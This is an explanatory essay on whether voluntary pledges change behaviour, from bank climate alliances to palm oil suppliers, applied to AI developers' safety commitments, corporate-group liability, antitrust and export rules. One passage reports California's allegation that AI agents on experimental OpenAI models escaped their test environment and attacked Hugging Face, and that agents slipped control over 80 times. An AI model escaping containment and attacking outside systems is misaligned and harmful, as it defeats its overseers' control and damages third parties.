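The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning the world would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. They also had to set targets for 2030, starting with the sectors where they could have the most effect. Each bank chose its own sectors. Italy's Banca Ifis set a target only for transport, while Deutsche Bank covered steel, oil and gas, power generation and transport.

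In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) used loan records from the European Central Bank to test whether joining made a difference. The records covered 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined. Like Akey and Appel, they compared changes in two groups, in this case the loans that members and non-members made to the same borrowers. To account for a bank growing or shrinking overall, they also looked at each member's lending in sectors it had not targeted.

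Member banks did not cut their lending to the sectors they had targeted. The estimate rules out a relative fall of more than 2.7% in lending to continuing borrowers. Joining made banks about three percentage points more likely to take on new borrowers in those sectors. Members also kept up their worldwide lending to mining, which here includes oil and gas, and did not charge polluting companies noticeably more.

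Sastry and colleagues also examined whether member banks kept lending but pressed their borrowers to pollute less. Companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely than others to set a climate target. Among 844 companies with verified emissions, those that borrowed mainly from members did not reduce their emissions more than the others.

The members' reputations did improve. Their ESG ratings rose by more than half a notch after the alliance began (one notch is the step from AA to AAA). This comparison included only members, so part of the rise could reflect a general rise in banks' ratings.

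The promise did not change lending, even in the sectors the banks had picked themselves, and corporate structure does not explain why. Sastry and colleagues added up the loans of every company in a group, and counted the group as a member if the parent or any of its banks had joined. A member that moved its oil loans to a sister company would therefore have shown no cut, but there was also no sign that members had cut anything. The data end in 2023, only about two years after most members joined, so some may have acted later.

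Members began leaving the alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reported that some American lawmakers alleged membership broke antitrust law. The alliance closed in October 2025. That month, a similar group for asset managers stopped asking its members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

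### Banks that did lend less

Banks that made climate commitments earlier behaved differently, cutting credit to high-emission borrowers after they committed. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024) studied banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, between 2015 and 2018. Among the 2,216 borrowers they followed worldwide, those with high emissions did not fully replace the lost credit elsewhere. Borrowers' total debt fell by about 5.5% for each standard deviation of higher emissions, compared with similar companies that had no ties to a committed bank.

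These borrowers invested less and shrank, but their emissions did not fall over the next three years. Kacperczyk and Peydró suggest that they may have sold their cleaner businesses and kept the dirtier ones. The borrowers' environmental ratings still rose slightly, mainly because they said more about opportunities such as clean technology. The researchers consider this consistent with greenwashing, which means making a company look better for the environment than it is. The banks could therefore show cleaner loan books even though the companies they had turned away had not cut their emissions.

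Kacperczyk and Peydró argue that the early commitments were more sincere, because banks made them before such pledges became normal. Their data may also explain some of the difference from the alliance study. They looked at syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to large companies. These loans made up less than 15% of banks' lending in the European data.

*Financed Emissions and Banks* (2026) found something similar after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, a treaty between governments rather than a bank pledge. Banks that had lent heavily to the energy sector cut the emissions linked to their new loans by about 20%, but only for companies with which they had no established relationship. The paper found no evidence that they got existing clients to pollute less.

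#### Where coal policies drew the line

The best evidence that a bank's promise can reduce pollution comes from policies on coal. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) examines the policies of 82 banks that had promised to restrict coal financing. It scores each policy from 0 to 1 by the share of possible coal loans the policy forbids. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 and the British bank Barclays 0.93.

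The table applies the two policies, as the researchers coded them, to four loan requests in 2021.

| Request | MUFG | Barclays |
|---|---|---|
| A loan to build a coal power plant | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A loan to open an ordinary mine for power-station coal | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A general loan to a company with 60% of its revenue from such coal | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A general loan to a company with 20% of its revenue from such coal | Allowed | Allowed until 2030 |

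Both banks could truthfully announce a coal policy. But a coal company that could not get a loan from MUFG for a new power plant could take out a general loan and spend it on the plant. Barclays closed most of this loophole by looking at the whole company.

The Barclays test still depends on corporate structure, because it measures coal's share of the parent company's revenue. A coal miner with $1 billion in revenue fails on its own. If it belongs to a group with $12 billion in total revenue and no other coal business, coal is only about 8% of the group's revenue, and the group passes even the stricter test planned for 2030. There is no evidence that a company has restructured to take advantage of this.

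Among banks with a policy, a one-standard-deviation increase in its strength was associated with a 19–24% fall in coal financing. Coal companies that depended on the stricter banks raised less debt and had little success finding other lenders. They were also more likely to close power plants, and the plants they kept open emitted less. Green and Vallee estimated total emissions savings by 2021 at one gigatonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, but the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers this to 0.62 gigatonnes.

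Coal was an unusually good target because mines and power plants need to borrow a lot of money, and the banks that adopted policies had been supplying 60% of the industry's debt financing. When only a few lenders withdraw from an industry, borrowers can more easily replace them. Precise wording also doesn't guarantee that banks will follow a policy. Green and Vallee cite research by Haushalter and colleagues, who found that banks did not follow their own earlier policies against mountaintop mining, in which companies blast away the tops of mountains to reach coal.

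### Companies with climate targets of their own

Banks can only influence other companies' emissions, so a company's promise about its own emissions should be easier to keep. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) studied 1,974 large companies, concentrated in polluting industries. The number with a long-term net-zero target rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024. The study matched companies that set a target with similar ones that had not yet done so, and compared their emissions before and after the target was set.

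Emissions did not fall sharply after companies set targets. Most estimates pointed to a gradual fall but were too imprecise to rule out no change. Companies with targets improved some of the more demanding parts of their climate planning, most clearly among early adopters. The improvement often began in the year before the announcement, so the target may have reflected work already under way rather than prompted it.

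Earlier research summarised by Dietz and Hastreiter found that companies were more likely to meet their targets or reduce emissions when the targets were more demanding or covered total emissions. A target for total emissions is harder to meet through growth alone than one for emissions per dollar of sales, which a company can lower by raising its prices. But a company could still reduce its reported total by selling a factory, as in the sales that Duchin and colleagues studied, so cuts at companies with targets do not establish that pollution fell overall.

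Evidence from banks in poorer countries is more favourable. *Walking the Talk* (Bernad, De Haas and Rud, 2025) surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices than those that had not. Their borrowers were also more likely to make green investments, according to surveys of 4,719 companies. However, environmentally minded companies tended to choose nearby banks that had signed. The pledges may have been sincere and helped these companies find a suitable lender, without making any company greener.

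### The Principles for Responsible Investment

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), launched in 2006 with UN support, commit investors to considering environmental, social and governance issues when they choose and manage investments. Signatories managed more than $120 trillion by the end of 2021, according to *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022). They held about half of the listed shares owned by institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers.

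Gibson Brandon and colleagues compared the ESG scores of shares held by signatories with those of shares held by other institutions. Outside the United States, signatories held shares with better scores. American signatories held shares with scores no better than those of other American investors, and their scores were worse if they had joined late, had recently earned poor returns or sold mainly to the general public. These signatories also did not improve companies' scores after investing in them.

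The researchers attribute the American result to commercial motives, a less developed market for ESG investing, and uncertainty about fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in clients' interests. The last of these is a more sympathetic explanation than greenwashing, since a fund manager may fear a lawsuit for putting climate goals ahead of returns. The better scores elsewhere don't prove that signing worked, because investors who already held higher-scoring shares may have been more willing to sign.

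Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, followed American mutual funds before and after their managers signed the UN's Principles for Responsible Investment. On average, the funds' ESG scores did not improve, and there was no evidence that they bought shares with high scores or sold those with low ones. Yet investors put more money into them, an increase of 4.3% a quarter over the six quarters after signing, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020). The published study, *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, also looked at how the funds voted and whether they pressed companies to change, and the results were similarly disappointing.

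#### How much of the money a pledge covered

Since 2018, the PRI has required each signatory to have a responsible investment policy that covers more than half of its assets. A fund company could run nearly half its money without such a policy and remain a signatory. Some net-zero pledges covered much less. In 2022, the asset manager Vanguard applied its initial net-zero target to about 4% of its assets, because most of its money was in index funds, which must hold whatever shares are in the index.

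A pledge that covers only part of a portfolio looks less effective in studies of the whole portfolio. If a signatory raises the average score of half its assets by one point and leaves the rest alone, its overall average rises by only half a point. That could hide a small improvement, but it does not readily explain why some American signatories did worse than non-signatories. In an earlier draft, *Responsible Institutional Investing Around the World* (2019), Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that American investors who only partly implemented ESG strategies had worse scores. Nobody has measured how much of the weak result comes from assets outside the pledge and how much from broken promises inside it.

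### Shadow companies in palm oil and timber

Large buyers of palm oil, wood and paper have promised not to buy from companies that clear forests, and many producers have made matching promises to keep those customers. Both kinds of promise depend on knowing which plantations belong to which group. A shadow company is one that a group appears to control although someone else officially owns it. It can work like this:

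1. A group promises to stop clearing forest on all its land.
2. A relative of the group's owners sets up another plantation company. Alternatively, an employee does so as a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf.
3. The new company clears forest. On paper, it has no connection to the group and is not an affiliate.
4. The group buys the company's produce, or takes over the land once the forest has gone.

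Wilmar, the world's largest palm oil trader, promised in December 2013 to end deforestation on its own plantations and among its suppliers. In 2018, Greenpeace reported that Gama, a palm oil group run by relatives of Wilmar's co-founder Martua Sitorus, had since cleared about 21,500 hectares of forest and peatland. Sitorus and his brother-in-law, who ran Wilmar's Indonesian business, resigned from Wilmar within weeks. The documented family ties do not prove that Wilmar directed Gama. But because Wilmar's promise also covered its suppliers, critics could object to its purchases from Gama without proving who controlled Gama.

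The evidence about nominees is more detailed for Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), the paper business of Indonesia's Sinar Mas group. In February 2013, APP promised that neither it nor its suppliers would clear natural forest. It described most of those suppliers as independent. The Associated Press checked this against hundreds of pages of corporate records and reported in December 2017 that nearly all of the supposedly independent suppliers had ties to Sinar Mas. The people named in the records as owners or directors included current and former Sinar Mas employees.

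Two such employees owned Muara Sungai Landai, a plantation company. APP had not declared it as a supplier, so the 2013 promise did not clearly apply to it. Greenpeace stopped advising APP on its forest policy in May 2018, saying satellite images showed that Muara Sungai Landai and another company linked to Sinar Mas had cleared almost 8,000 hectares since the promise.

The records show who held the shares. Nominee agreements are private, so the claim that the employees held them for Sinar Mas is an inference, but a reasonable one, since few office workers could afford a plantation company. APP maintained that its suppliers were independent. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, had cut ties with APP in 2007. In 2018 it halted talks about readmitting the company and asked for more information about APP's corporate structure. Forestry organisations have since written rules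 that take into account who really controls a company, not only who is registered as its owner.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Two features of these pledges also apply to AI companies' safety commitments. First, signatories benefit early. Money flowed into American funds after their managers signed, although the funds' investments did not become more responsible. An AI company likewise gets favourable coverage on the day it signs, usually long before anyone can check its conduct. Second, signatories have a large say in what their pledges cover. Banks chose their sectors, and AI companies write their own safety frameworks, including the definitions of which models and dangers are covered.

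A bank's climate pledge is mostly about what its borrowers do, whereas an AI developer promises to test and protect its own models. Banks' failure to reduce their borrowers' emissions is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer will run its tests. Lending is a better comparison, because a bank decides for itself whether to make a loan, and members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did not change their lending. The comparison with banks is much closer for cloud companies and venture funds, which supply or finance other companies' models.

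#### Copying a model

A company that sells a factory loses the factory's output, which makes selling costly. A developer, however, can license a model to a partner with looser rules and keep using it, and the partner may find new customers for it. Factory sales left total pollution about the same, but licensing could increase the total amount of risky activity, because the developer could continue the activity while the partner begins it.

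Coal policies were effective because borrowers had few other sources of finance. The ease of copying AI models also weakens this condition for AI. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so a promise that all of them kept could be very effective. But a customer refused by one developer may be able to get the same model from a reseller, or download a slightly weaker one with public weights.

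#### Measuring rare harm

Factories pollute every day, while the worst harms that AI pledges are meant to prevent, such as help with a biological attack, should be very rare. Suppose each of the sixteen White House signatories had a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in any year, independently of the others. The chance of no incident in five years would be 45%, or 67% if the pledge halved the risk at every company. The presence or absence of a single incident over five years would therefore be weak evidence of whether the pledge had worked.

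Researchers can study conduct instead, such as whether a company tested a model before release. That is a reasonable substitute, but ratings can rise without a change in conduct. The borrowers in Kacperczyk and Peydró's study raised their environmental ratings through better communication while their emissions stayed the same. A score based on what AI companies publish about their safety work, like the one Wang and colleagues compiled, could improve in the same way.

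Researchers studying AI commitments would also need to know which company did what. Sastry and colleagues could add up a banking group's loans because European banks must report them and the central bank keeps a database of which bank belongs to which group. AI has no such public inventory, so a study could miss activity that had moved to an affiliate, or blame a signatory for a model it had never handled.

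#### A handful of companies

The bank study used about ten million yearly observations of loans from particular banks to particular companies. There are too few frontier developers for any statistical study of their pledges to be nearly as precise. An average would also matter less, because one careless company could cause a disaster even if all the others kept their promises. But governments and journalists can examine each developer individually, which they could never do with thousands of borrowers or plantations.

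The small number also makes a shadow company less likely in frontier training. A developer would have to hide a very large supply of chips and electricity, along with researchers whose moves between companies often make the news. A company that only uses a model would be much easier to hide, since it could run a copy on rented computers with a small staff.

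## Why companies promise narrowly: liability, control and antitrust law

A company may keep a safety promise narrow on its lawyers' advice, without wanting to evade anything. If the promise covers the whole corporate group, people harmed by a subsidiary can cite it when they sue the parent, and regulators have more statements to check for deception. If it extends to independent partners, the company may have to impose terms that the partners can refuse or that competition law restricts. AI companies rarely explain the wording of their pledges, so these reasons are plausible but undocumented.

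### Liability for a subsidiary's conduct

#### The American rule

*United States v. Bestfoods*, the 1998 ruling after which subsidiaries did less to prevent pollution, concerned a chemical plant owned by a subsidiary of the food company CPC. According to Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?*, CPC chose the subsidiary's directors and appointed its own officials as officers there. One CPC official also took charge of shaping the subsidiary's environmental compliance policy. The trial court gave weight to these facts and held CPC liable for the clean-up.

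The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that owning a subsidiary, or even running it, does not in itself make a parent liable. A summary on Mondaq, from the law firm that argued the case for Bestfoods, gives two exceptions. A court can disregard the separation between the companies in the rare cases where the law allows it, or the parent can be liable for its own actions if it operated the polluting plant itself. The law firm Venable (1998) explained that operating a plant means managing, directing or carrying out activities such as waste disposal. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to re-examine what the CPC official had done at the plant.

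In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court treated setting general policies as a normal part of being a parent company. By that reasoning, publishing a rule that all subsidiaries must test their frontier models would not by itself make a parent liable for a subsidiary that skipped the tests. The parent would face a greater risk of liability if its own staff ran the tests and decided which models to release. But the case concerned a pollution law, and a court could take a different approach to AI. American courts can also hold a company liable for carelessly performing a safety task it has taken on for someone else, but they have usually required more than a parent's general safety guidelines to do so.

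#### The English rule

English courts have given group policies more weight. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued the mining company Vedanta and its Zambian subsidiary over toxic discharges from a copper mine. Like the American court, the UK Supreme Court started from the principle that a parent owes no duty to outsiders merely because it is the parent. But it held that there was "no limit" to the ways a parent might manage a group, as the law firm White & Case notes, so judges should look at what the parent actually did.

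A client briefing by White & Case lists three situations in which a parent might owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms:

- It issues group-wide policies, which the subsidiary carries out. If a policy contains a mistake, the parent may share responsibility for the result.
- It goes further and uses training, supervision and enforcement to make the subsidiary follow the policies.
- It claims in published material to supervise the subsidiary, even if it does not.

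The court thought the villagers could argue the last two against Vedanta. On the third, it said a parent's failure to act might be the "abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken" (quoted in RPC's *Duty of care can exist between parent company and third parties*).

In *Okpabi v. Shell*, Nigerian communities sued Shell over oil spills from its Nigerian subsidiary's pipelines. The Court of Appeal ruled against them, reasoning that mandatory policies "plainly cannot mean that a parent has taken control" of a subsidiary's operations (quoted in Sheehan, 2019). In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the decision, rejecting any general rule that group policies can never create a duty of care. It found that Shell's internal documents gave the communities an arguable case.

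#### The broader promise can carry more risk

The invented group from earlier shows how this could discourage a broad promise. P's subsidiary C releases a model that helps someone cause serious harm, and the victims sue P in England.

| What P did | The victims' case for a duty of care |
|---|---|
| Said nothing about C's models and left C alone | Very weak, since ownership is not enough |
| Announced that it supervises safety at every subsidiary, then did nothing | Arguable, because P publicly took on the responsibility |
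| Announced the same and enforced it | Stronger, because P really did supervise C |

P has the best defence if it ignores safety at C and the worst if it takes safety there seriously. However, a duty of care requires only reasonable care, so if P checked C's tests competently, it could owe a duty and still win the case. C's model would also be less likely to do harm. P is probably worst off in the middle row, where it has made a public claim but has no record of care to show a judge. A lawyer could therefore reasonably advise P either to promise less or to do more.

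Lawyers who advise companies seem to regard the risk as real but manageable. Freshfields described *Vedanta* as only a preliminary ruling on whether English courts could hear the claim, but one that might affect sustainability policies. Mayer Brown's *Responsible parenting* (2019) also stressed that the judges had made no findings on the facts. Cleary Gottlieb treated the case as a matter of managing risk in multinationals. *Okpabi* was also a preliminary ruling, so neither judgment held a parent liable for having a policy. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability.

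Some plaintiffs in the United States already cite a parent's safety role as a reason to sue it. In a complaint for Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2025) named OpenAI's nonprofit as the parent that "established the core safety mission it ultimately betrayed". In a June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that a Florida court could hear claims against the nonprofit, citing its responsibility for that mission and for publishing OpenAI's rules on how its models should behave.

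The nonprofit might still have been sued if it had made no safety pledge. Arnold & Porter (2003) pointed out that plaintiffs sue parent companies because they have more money, and because a jury may be less sympathetic to a large international corporation than to a local employer. In the Garcia case, the judge let claims against Google proceed because of what it had allegedly supplied and known, not because of a safety pledge.

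The liability argument is therefore a better reason to word commitments carefully than to leave subsidiaries out of them. It is also weaker for AI groups whose parent company develops the models itself, because the parent can already be liable for its own work.

### Deception and the literally true promise

A company also takes a legal risk when it breaks a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States, and most states have similar laws. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, such as whether to buy a product. The agency considers the overall impression, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive.

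#### When several companies are one enterprise

Courts can treat linked companies as a "common enterprise" and hold each liable for the others' deception. They look for signs that the companies operate as one business, such as common control, shared offices and staff, mingled money and joint advertising. Many of these cases involve small networks running a single scheme. A large group that keeps separate accounts and management would have a better defence.

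The doctrine determines which companies are liable once there is a deception, but it doesn't determine what a promise covers. Suppose L, the lab in the invented group, truthfully announces that it tests every frontier model it develops, and C then releases an untested frontier model. Even if a court treated L and C as a single enterprise, the FTC would still have to show that L's statement misled people.

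The FTC could argue that consumers took the statement to cover the whole group. That argument would be easier to make if L and C used the same brand, or if L had said "we" without explaining who "we" were. But L could answer that it made the promise in its own name and that every word was true. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom have probably never heard of it. A pledge made to a government and never used in advertising would be even harder to challenge.

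The law therefore rewards precise, narrow promises more than vague ones. This is reasonable, since readers can at least see what a precise promise leaves out. The public is worst served when a company makes a narrow promise but publicizes it as a broad one, and deception law is best suited to dealing with the publicity.

The FTC's powers generally do not extend to genuine nonprofits, so it might struggle to challenge a statement by OpenAI's nonprofit parent, even if it could act against the for-profit company for the same statement. State attorneys general do not face this limit.

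#### The cases of 2026

The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC report that the investigation covers allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. The agency has not described the conduct it is examining.

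Florida and California have sued OpenAI. Florida accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers. California sued on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Its case centres on an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored such tests closely and ran them in secure environments. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and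 Endangering the Public*, 2026).

Both states rely on statements OpenAI made about its own products and tests. Narrower promises would have helped OpenAI little here, because any promise it could plausibly have made would still have covered this conduct. The cases don't show how a court would treat a promise that the signatory kept while its affiliate did the opposite.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. California law makes such frameworks binding and forbids misleading statements about compliance. If a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a stronger reason to keep the framework's definitions narrow.

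### Control over partners and competition law

A company has little reason to promise what it cannot deliver. This is a fair argument against guaranteeing the conduct of a start-up in which it owns a minority stake, because it may be unable to control the start-up, as Microsoft found with AnyVision. The argument does not apply to a subsidiary that the parent can instruct. It applies in part to independent partners, because the company cannot instruct them but can refuse to deal with any that reject its safety terms.

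#### Terms for a partner

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two independent parties, and since 1984 the Supreme Court has treated a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single party. A parent can therefore impose the same safety rules on all its wholly owned companies without making an illegal agreement, so antitrust law is no reason to leave them out of a safety promise.

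The antitrust risk of an agreement with an outside company depends on the relationship between the parties. Suppose L licenses its model to R, an independent company, on condition that R forbids its customers from using it to design weapons. Courts judge most terms between a supplier and its customer by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They would probably uphold this one, because its safety purpose is obvious and R can look for another supplier.

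A licence restriction carries more antitrust risk if the supplier and the reseller also compete, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. A clause about how Microsoft sells OpenAI's model is an ordinary licence term. If the clause also restricted Microsoft's own models, it would be an agreement between rivals, which a court would examine more closely.

The antitrust risk is greatest if L and several competing labs agree not to supply any cloud company that rejects their safety terms. A court might treat that agreement as a boycott, even if each lab could lawfully have demanded the same terms alone. A pledge that requires every signatory to impose identical terms on its partners could raise this problem. Letting each signatory write its own terms would be safer, but some could then write weak ones.

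#### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and they want to represent paying users across the country. They argue that the rival companies agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

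The alleged agreement took place largely in public. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement signed by senior employees of several labs, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

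The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Executives can share an opinion, and even announce it on the same day, without making an agreement. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate the labs' discussions or at least enable them, which suggests he didn't think they had already reached a deal. Still, the plaintiffs used public support for safety as evidence, and that alone may make company lawyers nervous about the next joint pledge.

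The suit gives a company no reason to leave parts of its own corporate group out of a safety promise. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety or to companies asking the government for regulation. A parent that extends its testing promise to all its subsidiaries is making its own decision. The existing joint pledges also look fairly safe from antitrust claims, because each signatory mainly promises to test and protect its own models, and under the Seoul commitments each sets its own limits on risk.

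Some commentators think the labs have overstated the obstacle posed by antitrust law. The lawyer Miller says in a summary of his article *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

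Officials are also suspicious of the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Their doubts concern a coordinated slowdown, a much bigger step than a contract clause on misuse. But if regulators distrust the labs' motives, lawyers may advise caution about smaller joint measures too.

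### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI made much broader promises than those in the joint pledges. It wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit parent is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise nonprofits and could have challenged the plan in court. Both agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

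#### Which companies the promises bind

California's conditions are in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc., which has since become the OpenAI Foundation. They are the only parties, but the memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries". The White House commitments lack this kind of definition.

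The table shows how the memorandum deals with five OpenAI companies. The roles come from Florida's complaint.

| Company | Role | Position under the memorandum | Sued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent | The only OpenAI party | Florida, California |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company | Not a party, but has duties of its own | Florida, California |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo | Covered by "OpenAI" if a subsidiary | Florida |
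| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Develops and sells ChatGPT | Covered as a subsidiary; its lawyer signed for the nonprofit | Florida |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the core technology | Covered as a subsidiary | Florida |

If a subsidiary ignored a condition, California's clearest claim would be against the nonprofit, in a San Francisco court. It is less certain that the state could enforce the memorandum directly against the subsidiary, because one clause limits the terms to the parties. The memorandum addresses this by also requiring the for-profit company's certificate of incorporation to make directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. It also requires a separate contract that gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an effective right to approve the for-profit company's actions in this area.

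The committee oversees model development and deployment at the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates". It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the same powers among the conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the for-profit company's mission.

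A new subsidiary would therefore come under the committee without signing anything. OpenAI's joint venture with private equity firms probably comes under it too, if OpenAI owns most of the venture as reported. Microsoft does not, because OpenAI does not control it. The committee could delay a model before Microsoft received it, but the memorandum gives the committee no power over how Microsoft sells the model afterwards.

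#### Why these promises are broader

The most likely explanation is bargaining power. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, was for a separate philanthropic nonprofit with no explicit role in AI safety, according to the advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general could hold up a restructuring that OpenAI's investors wanted, so they could insist on more. The White House had no comparable power over the companies that signed its pledges. OpenAI's acceptance also suggests that a company can tolerate the legal risks of a group-wide promise when it has enough to gain.

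Most of the clauses specify who makes decisions about safety rather than which tests a model must pass. One of the few that deals with safety measures directly says only that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

Critics also doubt the committee's independence. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics called the deal full of holes when OpenAI announced it. A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card* found that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. That meets the memorandum's minimum. The two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

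The July attack on Hugging Face happened during model development, which the committee already had authority to oversee. California sued over the attack under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, not for breach of the memorandum. A breach would have been hard to identify, because OpenAI had promised that the committee would have the power to intervene, not that its agents would stay contained.

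## Rules that already cover whole corporate groups

Export officials, carbon accountants, forest certifiers and bank supervisors have all had to decide which companies to treat as one group, often after someone used a company the existing rule didn't name to get around it. The simplest definitions count shares, which are easy to add up but also easy for an owner to adjust. Others depend on control, which is harder to give up only on paper but also harder for an outsider to prove. California's and New York's AI laws already include a control test, but only to decide how large a developer is.

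### The 50% rule for export controls

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them certain goods. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless the department listed those too. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that a listed company could set up a new foreign company and buy through it. The bureau kept adding such companies to the list, but their owners could create more.

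The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, replaced this with an ownership threshold. It restricts any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies, directly or through other companies. The Treasury had long used the same threshold for financial sanctions. To apply the rule, exporters add together the stakes of different listed owners and work through a chain of companies one step at a time.

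| Who owns the company | Sum | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| One listed company holds 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Two listed companies hold 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes |
| Two listed companies hold 30% and 19% | 49% | No, but the exporter must look more closely |
| A listed company holds 60% of A, and A holds 60% of B | 36% of B, by multiplication | Yes, both A and B |
| A listed company holds 49% of A, and A holds all of B | 49% of B | No, but the exporter must look more closely |

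The listed company controls B because it can outvote everyone else at A, and A can outvote everyone else at B. Multiplying the two 60% stakes gives the listed company's share of B's profits, which is 36%, so a rule that required a majority by that measure would not cover B.

Adding stakes together can also restrict a company that no listed owner controls. The owners with 30% and 25% may be rivals who never vote the same way, but the bureau still restricts their company because it worries that the goods will reach one of them. A test based on control would probably not cover the company unless the two owners cooperated.

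The obvious way to avoid the rule is to own only 49% of a company. The bureau treats a significant minority stake, or shared directors, only as a "red flag" that calls for further checks, although it can still list such a company by name. The Treasury has found that an owner can keep control with less than half. In 2019 it lifted sanctions on En+, a Russian energy and metals group, after the businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70% to just under 45%. It also insisted on a cap on his votes and a mostly independent board, which suggests it did not think the smaller stake was enough to end his control.

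Under the rule, exporters must trace who owns their customers, and they are liable even for honest mistakes. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, the exporter must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exemption. A buyer therefore gains little by keeping the size of a stake secret. The bureau expected the change to the Entity List to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year. That figure does not include the work of checking customers that turn out to be unrestricted.

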